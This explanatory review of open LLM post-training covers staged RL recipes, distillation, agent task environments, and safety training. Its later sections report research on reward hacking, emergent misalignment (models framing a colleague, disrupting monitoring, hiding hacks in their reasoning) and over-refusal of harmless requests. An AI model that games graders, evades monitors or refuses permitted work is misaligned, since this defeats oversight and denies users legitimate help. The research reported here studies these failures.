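Each stage improved its target, but the table cannot show how it affected everything else because the team did not use the same set of tests throughout. For example, the SWE-bench score was back at 65.6 in the finished model, and either of the last two stages could have caused the change. Chang and colleagues say their order of stages worked, but do not claim to have shown that it was the best.

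The team judged that choosing prompts of suitable difficulty mattered more in the reasoning stage than the choice of algorithm. They discarded problems that GPT-OSS never solved, since these might have wrong answer keys, and problems that their own model never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. During the coding stage, up to 28% of answers hit the 64,000-token limit, so the team doubled it, and scores started rising again.

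For instruction-following, a language model wrote a checklist for each prompt, and an answer earned a reward only if it met every item. When the team added optional items, the model being trained began to write long, redundant answers that covered as many of them as possible.

Amazon's search stage provides new evidence on whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation. Khatri and colleagues found that this hardly mattered for math problems with exact answers. In the search stage, however, a language model gave partial credit and sometimes gave the same answer different grades. If 15 of 16 answers get the same score and one scores 0.1 higher, division gives that answer an advantage of 3.75, the same as if it alone had been fully correct. Dividing therefore turns small grading errors into strong signals. During training, success on held-out questions rose from 55.8% to 64.8% without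 division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it.

**Preference prompts that did not work.** The reward model for the last stage was Skywork-Reward-V2 on a Qwen3 base. Chang and colleagues tried several sources of prompts and reported three failures:

- Unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset made the model worse at coding and instruction-following.
- Prompts from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model could not score the answers reliably. The reward rose slowly, while science and instruction-following got worse.
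- Instruction-following and agent prompts were unsuitable because the reward model could not tell whether an answer met complex requirements.

Amazon settled on HH-RLHF after removing examples with empty or broken answers. It is the oldest of these datasets and has the shortest answers, so the reward model's ability limited the choice of prompts. Malik and colleagues had found that PPO often fails when the reward model and the policy come from different base models, as they did here. This mismatch may explain some of the trouble, but Amazon did not test a reward model built on GLM.

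Amazon's paper gives the settings for every stage and download locations for the SFT datasets. It gives no download location for the finished model, the prompts Amazon wrote for reinforcement learning, or Amazon's modified training software. The base model's pretraining data are also private. Another group could follow the recipe closely but would have to recreate several of the missing parts.

### Marin Snowball

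Published recipes usually leave out failed attempts, but Marin, an open project run by the nonprofit Open Athena, puts its work online as it happens. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how the project post-trained Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active. Marin recorded more than 100 post-trained variants, each with its data, its code and the reasons for its design.

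The version released in October 2026 descends from 14 of these models. Its family tree has 15 connections and four kinds of step: SFT, RLVR, model merging, and a preference method called final-token preference optimization. Merging combines the weights of separately trained models into one. Each generation was better overall, but most of the variants got worse on at least some tests. This record shows the long search behind the few stages that appear in a finished recipe.

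Marin ranked Snowball and similar models on each of its tests, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks. Snowball averaged 8.13 and GPT-OSS averaged 8.93. Under the statistical test Marin used, a gap between two averages must exceed 4.14 to be unlikely to be due to chance. This gap is 0.80, so the results support Feuer's description of Snowball as about as good as GPT-OSS, but not a claim that it is better.

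Feuer says open groups lack mature software and enough good public data for reinforcement learning. Some new companies get around the data shortage by buying private datasets. Marin instead adapted the open tools SkyRL and Harbor and accepted help from outside researchers. One of them used a new SFT method to improve Snowball's performance on terminal tasks, and another trained a version that specializes in coding. Feuer announced that a full technical report would follow in November 2026.

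### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Rufus-Air learns its skills one after another, and every stage changes the same weights. Several companies now train the skills separately and combine them at the end. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* describes the method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in three steps:

1. Train a specialist for each subject, such as math, code or work with tools, through SFT and then reinforcement learning.
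2. Have a general model, the student, write its own answers to prompts from all the subjects.
3. For each answer, compare the student's probabilities with those of the specialist in that subject, token by token, and train the student to bring them closer.

If $\pi_T$ is the specialist for prompt $x$, the student $\pi_\theta$ minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

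This is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. It has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF, with the specialist in place of the reference model. Suppose the student generates a token it gave a probability of 0.6. If the specialist gives that token only 0.2, the term is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and training makes the token less probable. If the specialist gives it 0.9, the term is about −0.4, and training makes it more probable.

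In on-policy distillation, the teacher evaluates text that the student wrote, so the student practices continuing from its own mistakes, which it doesn't do in ordinary distillation. The teacher's feedback is also more detailed than RLVR's single reward per answer.

Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, using about six specialists. DeepSeek V4 followed in April with more than ten. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, also used more than ten and went through the process twice, with improved teachers the second time. Other developers used different designs. The recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, for example, trains three specialists, fine-tunes one model on their written answers, and finishes with more reinforcement learning.

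Interconnects gives two main reasons for the change. Training on math, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others, and separate teams can work on separate specialists at the same time. The Olmo 3 experiments only partly support the first reason. Mixing subjects lowered the reward in each, but test scores did not fall. Those models were small and did little work with tools, so the conflict between skills may be worse at the companies' scale.

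The second reason helps explain why Olmo 3 had a simpler recipe. Lambert, who worked on it, said its post-training was already close to the limit of what the Allen Institute could organize. The team added reasoning to the Tülu 3 recipe instead of rebuilding DeepSeek's. He thinks this was easier but left less room for improvement, though he doubts DeepSeek's approach would have helped models as small as Olmo 3.

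Outsiders can reproduce the method itself. The loss is simple, and the reinforcement learning stages of Rufus-Air show how to train a model for one skill at a time on 64 to 256 GPUs. The group does need access to the teachers' token probabilities, and the loss is easiest to apply when teacher and student share a tokenizer. A group that trains all its specialists from one open base model meets both conditions.

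Reproducing a particular company's result is much harder. A downloaded student model does not include the specialist models that taught it, and without them or their training data, a group can only build substitutes. It is also unclear how much an open group would gain from the method. Chang and colleagues mention it as an alternative they did not try, and Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and the released Snowball did not use it. A direct test would be to train the same base model with and without the method, using the same prompts and amount of compute.

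## Open training environments for agents

Each of Rufus-Air's three agent stages used roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tasks, while its reasoning stage used more than 121,000 prompts. A math problem needs only a question and a known answer, but an agent task also needs something for the agent to act on, such as a computer or a website, and every attempt changes it. In 2026, open groups built thousands of such tasks and then found that many were faulty.

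### The parts of an environment

Base models learn from documents, which anyone can reuse once they are written. The record of an agent's work is also a document that can be used for SFT, but it contains only the actions the agent took. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains that the record leaves out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Reinforcement learning needs that information because the model tries many approaches to the same task.

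The training system therefore needs an environment, a task that it can restart from the same point as often as necessary. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, names four parts, which he calls the world, the intent, the tools and the grader:

- The **starting state** might be a copy of a program's files, with everything needed to run it.
- The **instruction** tells the agent what someone wants done.
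- The **tools** let the agent act, for example through a command line or a web browser.
- The **grader** inspects the result and gives a reward.

Programmers already preserve most of these parts. They keep old versions of their code, package programs with the software they depend on, and write tests. Hall thinks this is why agents learned programming before other kinds of work.

Few code changes make usable tasks. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects. It kept only those that the project had accepted, that were linked to a description of the problem, and that changed a test. The description could then serve as the instruction and the test as the grader. Only 11,407 qualified, and about 80% of those failed at the next step, for instance because the old version of the program no longer installed.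 This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original collection.

Many of these tasks were still unfair. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of them, then removed more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems. The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. According to Hall, a later audit found that about a sixth of these were broken too.

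SWE-smith, a set of training tasks, takes the opposite approach. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* reports that SWE-smith's developers inserted bugs into working programs and kept the tests that caught them, so they did not have to search for suitable pull requests.

### How TMax makes and repairs tasks

TMax, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington first released in June 2026, needs no existing code. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, used language models to write tasks for terminal agents, which work by typing commands:

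1. A program draws values for nine properties of the task. Three set the subject and the skills. The others include the kind of user, the programming language, the length of the solution and the type of grader.
2. Gemini 3 Pro writes the instruction, the files, the tests and the setup of a sandbox, an isolated computer system in which the agent can work.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the task and labels any fault.
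4. The same model rewrites the tests or cleans up the starting files if it can. The team discards tasks that it does not repair.

Some graders compare text exactly. Others check that a program gives the same output as a reference program on random inputs, or that a security filter blocks every malicious file and passes every harmless one. The team can make a task harder by raising a threshold, such as the required accuracy. Some tasks include an image, recording or video, which the agent reads with ordinary command-line programs, so the model only has to handle text.

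Steps 3 and 4 were not part of the first release. When the team added them, the judge found a fault in more than nine tenths of the 14,601 tasks:

| Judge's label | Tasks | Share | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader too weak to enforce a correct solution | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 |
| Answer or tests visible in the starting files | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 |
| Instruction and grader contradict each other | 441 | 3.0% | 432 |
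| Other faults | 283 | 1.9% | 0 |
| No fault | 1,125 | 7.7% | – |

The final set of 13,565 tasks combines the repaired tasks with the faultless ones. The team did not label the repaired tasks again, so the number of remaining faults is unknown.

The idea for the audit came from Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*. In August they had checked the original TMax tasks for the same kinds of fault and found at least one fault in more than 60% of them. The gap between 60% and 92% suggests that such counts depend heavily on the judge, though both teams found problems in most of the tasks.

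Yao and colleagues discarded faulty tasks instead of repairing them. They also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500, fewer than 30% of the full set. Reinforcement learning on the remaining tasks produced gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1 that were on average 30% larger than with the full set. They had also added a small penalty for repeating fruitless actions, so the larger gains can't be attributed to filtering alone.

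Repairing the tasks also improved training. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training on the original tasks and 29.6% after training on the repaired set, a difference of only about one standard error. The improvement was clearer on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 tasks for quicker testing, where the scores were 59.8% and 65.6%.

### Thirteen datasets under one method

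Ivison and colleagues trained with DPPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out tokens to which the sampling and training programs give clearly different probabilities. Each step used 32 rollouts for each of eight tasks. The team did not check in advance whether a strong model could solve every task, because a group of rollouts with equal rewards has no effect on training. The 9-billion-parameter model failed all 32 attempts at roughly 40% of the tasks it was given.

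Training often collapsed after about 300 steps. Larger groups and 32-bit precision in the model's final layer made it more stable. Reducing faults in the sandbox system also helped, and could allow training to run smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300.

The team then used the same method on 12 other public datasets, always starting from Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives six of the 13 results. The Gemini 3 Flash column shows how often that model solved tasks from a sample on its first try.

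| Training tasks | How their developers made them | Number | Gemini 3 Flash | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 49.4 | 20.5 |
| TerminalTraj | From code repositories | 5,138 | 54% | 52.5 | 15.9 |
| CLI-Gym | By disrupting working software | 1,524 | 41% | 61.6 | 24.6 |
| SWE-smith | By inserting bugs | 59,136 | 54% | 60.2 | 27.3 |
| RST | By rewriting seed tasks to be harder | 37,484 | – | 63.4 | 27.3 |
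| Endless Terminals | With a language model | 2,492 | 92% | 62.0 | 28.4 |
| TMax | With a language model, then repaired | 13,565 | 49% | 65.6 | 29.6 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so TMax's 9.1-point gain over the starting model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is well outside the margin of error, but its lead over the next best datasets is not. The number of tasks doesn't explain the ranking, because Endless Terminals came close to TMax with fewer than 2,500 tasks.

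The tasks in Endless Terminals are also easy, which wastes computing power. As the model improved, the number of tasks it solved on every attempt grew, and by the end of training each step generated seven times as many rollouts as a full batch required.

Training on TMax also raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.2% to 55.3%. When the model had access to a terminal, its score on AIME problems rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it learned to use the terminal for geometry. The recipe barely raised the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of a stronger Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters, from 43.6% to 43.9%.

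### OpenThoughts-Agent

The OpenThoughts project released its first data for agents in December 2025 and followed it in June 2026 with a larger study, mostly about SFT. The training examples are traces, records of everything a teacher model wrote and did while working on a task. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 experiments to find out which traces work best. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 traces, which took 160 GPU-hours, and tested it on three benchmarks.

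The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores on a sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32.3%. SWE-smith was the best source for that test, while questions from Super User, a Stack Exchange site about computers, gave the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Mixing the top four sources produced a more balanced model than using only the best one.

As in the earlier OpenThoughts work, the strongest model was not the best teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex led the five candidate teachers on the benchmarks, but its students averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for students of the older open-weight model GLM-4.7. Keeping only traces with at least five turns also helped, even when the team held the number of training tokens constant.

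To go from 10,000 to 100,000 traces, the team first generated more traces per task, but scores stopped improving at about 31,600 traces. One of the four sources had only 997 different questions. Rewriting these into more than 21,000 versions let scores keep rising. At the smaller scale, rewriting tasks had brought no reliable benefit.

The final model, fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B, had the highest average among open-data models of its size and generation:

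| Model | Training traces | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MedAgentBench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | – | 29.1 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 22.8 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 264,000 | 41.9 | 25.1 | 62.6 | 40.9 |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | 100,000 | 54.0 | 26.2 | 47.8 | 44.8 |

The new model scored 1.1 points higher than Nvidia's Nemotron model on Terminal-Bench, a lead too small to mean much, and it did much worse on the medical test. But it used fewer than half as many traces as Nemotron.

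Raoof and colleagues also compared eight sources of tasks for reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The best source was a set of programming puzzles that each ask for a single Python function. The puzzles all run in the same software setup, which makes them reliable. Training on them raised the average score on the three benchmarks from 15.1% to 21.7%, while SWE-smith, the best source for SFT, brought no gain. SWE-smith worked well in the TMax comparison, so it may not have helped here because the starting model had already learned from SWE-smith traces.

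Whether SFT is useful before reinforcement learning also depends on the model. Reinforcement learning hardly helped Qwen3-8B without prior SFT. But when Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned the newer Qwen3.5-9B on existing SFT data, its score on Terminal-Bench Lite fell by about 10 points, so they skipped SFT for that model.

### Whether a public stock of tasks exists

Hall, who writes for the nonprofit behind Marin, argues that post-training has no equivalent of the public text that made pretraining possible. Wikipedia's editors, programmers and millions of website owners wrote that text for their own reasons, and the archive Common Crawl has collected about 10 petabytes of it. A task, by contrast, happens once. Someone wants something, acts, sees what happens and often changes the goal. Usually nobody records the starting conditions or what would have counted as success, so filtering can't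 recover them. Hall compares building tasks to manufacturing.

Public collections are larger than his title suggests. Three months earlier, Prime Intellect had put 23 of them into one format, with about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 terminal tasks and 137,600 search tasks. The company sells the sandboxes that run such tasks, so it benefits from a large total, but it also published the results of its checks. A sound software task must fail when the agent changes nothing and pass when a program applies the known fix. Only 6,275 of 32,079 tasks in one collection passed this check and other filters, compared with 4,522 of 4,578 in another.

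These checks miss some faults. A test may require the exact error message from the original fix and so reject a correct solution that words it differently. The original fix always passes such a test, so the check cannot reveal the problem. Prime Intellect reported that all 14,600 TMax sandboxes started properly, but the later audit found weak graders in most of the same tasks.

By Hall's definition, most of the search tasks are also incomplete. They provide questions and a way to score the answers, but users have to supply the search tool. The live web changes between attempts, so the agent can't restart from the same state. BrowseComp-Plus is an exception because it comes with a fixed set of 100,195 documents.

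There are far fewer open environments outside these three areas. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, where outside contributors share environments, and used many of them to train INTELLECT-3. Yet the company's *General Agent* (2026) calls open environments with thousands of tools scarce, and releases one in which an agent keeps writing new and harder tasks. Professional work is also difficult to score, because no unit test can judge a legal or financial memo. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes training on such work with a reward designed for each task, and reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six benchmarks.

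Hall's argument therefore holds for most kinds of work but is too strong for programming, where public tasks exist and their main weakness is quality. Synthetic tasks can add to them without help from a commercial model. Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write, check and repair 3,100 tasks, and training on them raised the same model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 27.3%. Making a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. But a model can only write tasks about work it already knows something about, so synthetic tasks are less likely to help in the professions Hall has in mind.

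### The cost of long rollouts

Each rollout needs its own sandbox for as long as the agent works. Ivison and colleagues estimated that the sandboxes for one training run of their 9-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,150 from Daytona, a hosting company. The run also used eight machines with H100 GPUs for one to two days. If each machine has eight GPUs and each GPU costs $2 an hour, that adds roughly $3,000 to $6,000. At Daytona's prices, sandboxes for the 13 training runs in the dataset comparison would have cost about $41,000.

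Raoof and colleagues built their own sandbox system on a university-style computing cluster instead. It could not run a few of the test tasks, and it installed software more slowly than Daytona's, so agents ran out of time more often. They warn that the expense of running many sandboxes may still put this kind of training out of reach for academic groups. They lacked the compute to use reinforcement learning on models larger than 8 billion parameters. Their main run took 46 hours on 24 A100 GPUs.

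Companies train on much longer tasks than TMax, which stops its agents after 64 tool calls. In his November 2026 talk, Lambert showed figures from one day of a Microsoft AI training run, covering a million rollouts. The median math or science rollout took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

Shorter rollouts cost less, but the agents that Zhu and colleagues trained needed many turns to benefit from their training. With few turns, they sometimes did worse than their base models. Varying the turn limit during training made them more reliable under both short and long limits.

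Grading adds to the cost of training when tests cannot check the result. Lambert says current environments rely heavily on language models to grade such work. A run of TMax's size, with 256 rollouts in each of 500 steps, would need at least 128,000 judgments, each of which may require the grader to read a long report or a whole set of files. Lambert compares the position of academic groups in complete, large-scale post-training to their position in pretraining at the start of 2023, and thinks only substantial funding can change it.

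## Safety behaviour in open recipes

A model that follows instructions well will also follow harmful ones unless its training teaches it to refuse. Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF data covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, but many open recipes, including Alpaca and Zephyr, covered only helpfulness. The Allen Institute's later recipes include safety data and tests. Their results show that public data can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and that later training can partly undo this.

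### How Tülu 3 learned to refuse

Safety examples make up about 12% of Tülu 3's SFT data. Most come from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which contain openly harmful requests, disguised ones (jailbreaks) and harmless ones. The rest come from CoCoNot, which covers other requests a model should not simply carry out, such as questions that lack necessary information. The team also used contrastive prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble ones a model should refuse. *Tulu 3* reports that these helped keep the model from refusing too often.

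When the team left out the safety datasets, the 8B SFT model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores hardly changed. The safety data therefore made the model safer with little loss on most other measures.

The safety score is the average of six tests. A classifier called WildGuard labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. One of the tests, XSTest, has 200 unsafe requests that a model should refuse and 250 similarly worded safe requests that it should answer.

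| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 92.7 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| DoAnythingNow | 45.0 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 65.6 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Average | 75.2 | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

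The finished model scored 10 points higher than Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model, and at 70 billion parameters the lead was 12 points. Some of this lead may arise because two of the tests come from the same projects as the training data. The team deleted overlapping examples, but it had no held-out safety test. The classifier also makes mistakes, so differences of a point or two between models mean little. *WildGuard* (2024) reports an F1 score of 88.6 for the classifier's refusal detection on a test made by its developers. F1 counts both missed refusals and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

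Both stages after SFT lowered the average safety score, mostly because the model refused fewer jailbreaks. The preference data may have contributed, because GPT-4o did not rate answers on harmlessness. It rated them on the same four qualities that GPT-4 had used for UltraFeedback.

### Refusing too little and too much

A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. WildJailbreak's test set therefore pairs 2,000 disguised harmful requests with a smaller set of harmless ones in the same style. Ettinger and colleagues report the two results separately for Olmo 3, whose SFT data for the Think models contain about 4% safety examples:

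| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average of six safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after SFT | 80.9% | 88.1% | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after DPO | 72.5% | 96.4% | 89.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, finished | 69.1% | 98.0% | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, finished | 39.0% | 98.8% | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 25.6% | 99.7% | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 71.7% | 92.3% | 83.6 |
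| Qwen3 32B | 12.6% | 100.0% | 69.0 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 99.6% | 5.7% | 88.5 |

DPO and reinforcement learning made the 7B Instruct model more compliant with both harmless and harmful requests. The share of harmless requests it answered rose by 10 percentage points, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell by 12. The average score barely changed after DPO, despite this large shift in behavior.

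K2-V2, a fully open model from another group, refused 94% of the harmless requests but had a higher average safety score than Olmo 3.1 Think. Harmless requests count for only a twelfth of that score, so a developer who looks only at the average could mistake excessive refusal for safety.

Longer reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on the 32B Think model. Between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, its refusals of harmful requests rose by 46 points, though safety was not one of the four subjects in that stage. Its score on StrongReject, a test the team had not used during development, rose less, from 80.8 to 90.5. But its accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 88.2% to 85.5%.

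### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Safety researchers have found that further fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, even when the new data are harmless. In a mild example, Tülu 3's RLVR stage used only math problems and instructions with format rules, yet the 8B model's safety score fell by 1.7 points. In the same tests, a 70B Nemotron model that Nvidia trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69.0, compared with 76.5 for the Meta model.

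OpenThinker3-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only on math, code and science, lost far more. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the Qwen model scored 73.4 for safety and OpenThinker3-7B scored 31.6. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the score fell from 80.1 to 26.7. The team ran the same six tests on both models, but did so to compare each with Olmo 3, not to study this effect.

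A group that further trains someone else's chat model can't assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests. The group can mix safety examples into its own data and repeat the safety tests after every training stage.

### Training a character

Refusals are only one part of how an assistant treats people. Companies also shape its manner and apparent values, which they call character training, but they have not published their full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, provided the first open implementation. They trained 11 personas, including humorous, loving and deliberately malicious ones, into each of three open-weight chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The method has three stages:

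1. **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten statements in the first person that describe the character.
2. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, reads the constitution and answers prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. DPO then uses the larger model's answers as the chosen ones.
3. **Introspection.** The trained model writes 10,000 texts about itself and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts strengthens the character and adds details missing from the constitution.

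Models' descriptions of their own personality are unreliable, so the team tested which traits the models chose to show. It gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. The team turned 25,000 of these choices into a ranking of traits, using the Elo rating system from chess. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving persona. The models also avoided traits opposed to the persona, although the constitutions described only the desired ones.

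When the researchers told models to stop role-playing, those trained on a character stayed in it more often than those given only a written instruction, which often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. The introspection stage also made the persona easier to identify in a test where the original Llama model gave the first answer in a conversation and a trained version gave the second. A classifier identified the persona in the second answer with an F1 score of 0.79 after distillation alone and 0.95 after introspection.

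Maiya and colleagues found little loss of general ability, with some exceptions. The malicious persona lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4 to 53.9, partly because its constitution called for misleading answers. The loving persona lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score from 54.7 to 47.4, a drop much larger than the standard error of 1.2.

The researchers acknowledge that using models to judge other models weakens their evidence. GLM-4.5-Air was both the teacher and the judge of traits and coherence, so it may have favored its own style. The study also did not measure how often the models refuse harmful requests. In one example, Llama models with five different personas all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own tone.

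### Reward hacking in open environments

Reward hacking is a form of over-optimization in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. Amazon left preference training until last for Rufus-Air because of reward hacking. Agents have more opportunities for it than chat models because they can often access the files and programs that determine their reward.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 331 tasks from popular open benchmarks in which an agent can pass the grader without solving the problem as intended. It includes 3,632 records of such hacks and 2,352 of legitimate solutions, all by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The hacks exploit weaknesses in individual tasks rather than in the shared testing software, so one repair cannot remove them all.

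*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains that the collectors added text encouraging hacking to the agents' instructions. These numbers therefore do not measure how often models cheat unprompted. The dataset is better evidence about weak graders than about the models' own tendencies.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures cheating by planting opportunities for it in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. For example, an agent may find a hidden solution or be able to read the tests. Because the researchers know where these opportunities are, a program can record whether the agent uses them, but it cannot detect hacks that nobody planted. Researchers can also train and compare hack detectors on *RH-Detect* (2026), which combined nine public datasets with 72,384 entries for its experiments and later added Terminal Wrench.

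Models can also learn reward hacking from a teacher model's answers. *Countdown-Code* describes an environment that records both whether an answer passes the tests and whether it is mathematically correct, which exposes hacks that pass the tests without being correct. Open-weight models learned to hack when only 1% of the SFT examples contained hacks, and reinforcement learning then made hacking more common and spread it to other kinds of task. This matters for open recipes because many of them distill other models' answers, and checking only that those answers pass their tests would leave the hacks in the training data.

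### Whether hacking leads to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to hack rewards also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave the model information about ways to hack rewards, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments.

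Outsiders had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They made a set of programming problems vulnerable to three hacks and trained the models on them with DAPO. In one version, they described the hacks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty.

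In the other version, the prompt contained no hints. The team instead trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers about the hacks, followed by a short round of instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved in two of the six tests and on average over all six:

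| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The team consistently reproduced reward hacking but only partly reproduced the wider misconduct. The framing test alone accounts for about five sixths of the highest average. The 7B model also drifted slightly toward misconduct in a control run with the hacks disabled, so hacking may not explain all of its score. The 32B model's increase over the control run was statistically significant. Training on the documents alone had already made the 32B model and the larger GPT-OSS model misbehave more, which Anthropic had not seen in its own experiment.

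Golechha and colleagues also noticed that, with a stronger KL penalty, Olmo 32B more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then used a hack without mentioning it. This is a problem for anyone who monitors a model's written reasoning.

Another attempt on open models found that hacking spread even less to other misconduct. Researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on more varied coding tasks, without first teaching them about the hacks. Both models came to hack often, sometimes in unfamiliar settings, but they showed almost no other new misconduct. The earlier experiments may have found more spread because their documents taught models to associate hacking with a bad character, though the models and tasks also differed. So far, outside work supports Anthropic's finding that the spread can happen, but doesn't show that it usually does.

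### What fully open models let researchers test

Outsiders can only study how a closed model responds. With open weights, they can also examine the model's internal activity, but they can't return to an earlier stage of its training. Golechha and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developers had released versions from every stage. They could add their documents before any post-training, as Anthropic had done, and dilute them with Olmo's own training data. With GPT-OSS, they had to start from a model that OpenAI had already post-trained. If such a model resists misconduct, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether earlier safety training is the reason.

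Published data also lets researchers test whether particular examples cause a behaviour, by removing them and retraining. Tülu 3 did this with its safety examples. Researchers can search the SFT data for hacks and check whether a model trained without them still cheats. By comparing intermediate versions of the model, they can find the training stage at which a refusal or an unwanted behaviour first appears.

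These tests still cover much smaller models than the companies' best ones, on simpler tasks. Researchers cannot fully explain Olmo 3's refusals even from its published data, because DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers to the safety prompts in the Think models' SFT data, and DeepSeek-R1's own training data are private.

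## Yearly reviews and measures of progress

Nathan Lambert has reviewed the state of post-training in talks since 2023, and Sebastian Raschka writes a yearly article on language models in general. Other groups publish indices of model openness and use, or estimate how many months open models are behind closed ones. Their definitions of "open" differ, and some of the reviewers also build the models they review.

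### What Lambert expected and what happened

Lambert gave his first tutorial on the subject in 2023 at the machine learning conference ICML. He recalled in Interconnects in January 2025 that it had felt like a review of the InstructGPT paper because there were no reproduced results to draw on. He began 2024 by predicting that open post-training would not match GPT-4, and a year later he thought the prediction still held.

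By January 2025 he was nevertheless far more optimistic. In 2024 researchers had still been arguing about whether DPO could replace PPO and whether AI feedback worked for RLHF. Now they were refining methods they agreed on. Lambert made two forecasts that later events can test:

- Post-training would be the next area in which developers scaled up their computing power.
- The first open "replications" of OpenAI's o1 would be partial. Groups would do more post-training on reasoning problems, without the special pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning that he believed OpenAI used.

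The first forecast proved right at the largest companies. According to the SemiAnalysis estimates he cites, post-training takes more than half of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute by late 2026. The companies have not published these shares, and the figures for the later quarters are projections.

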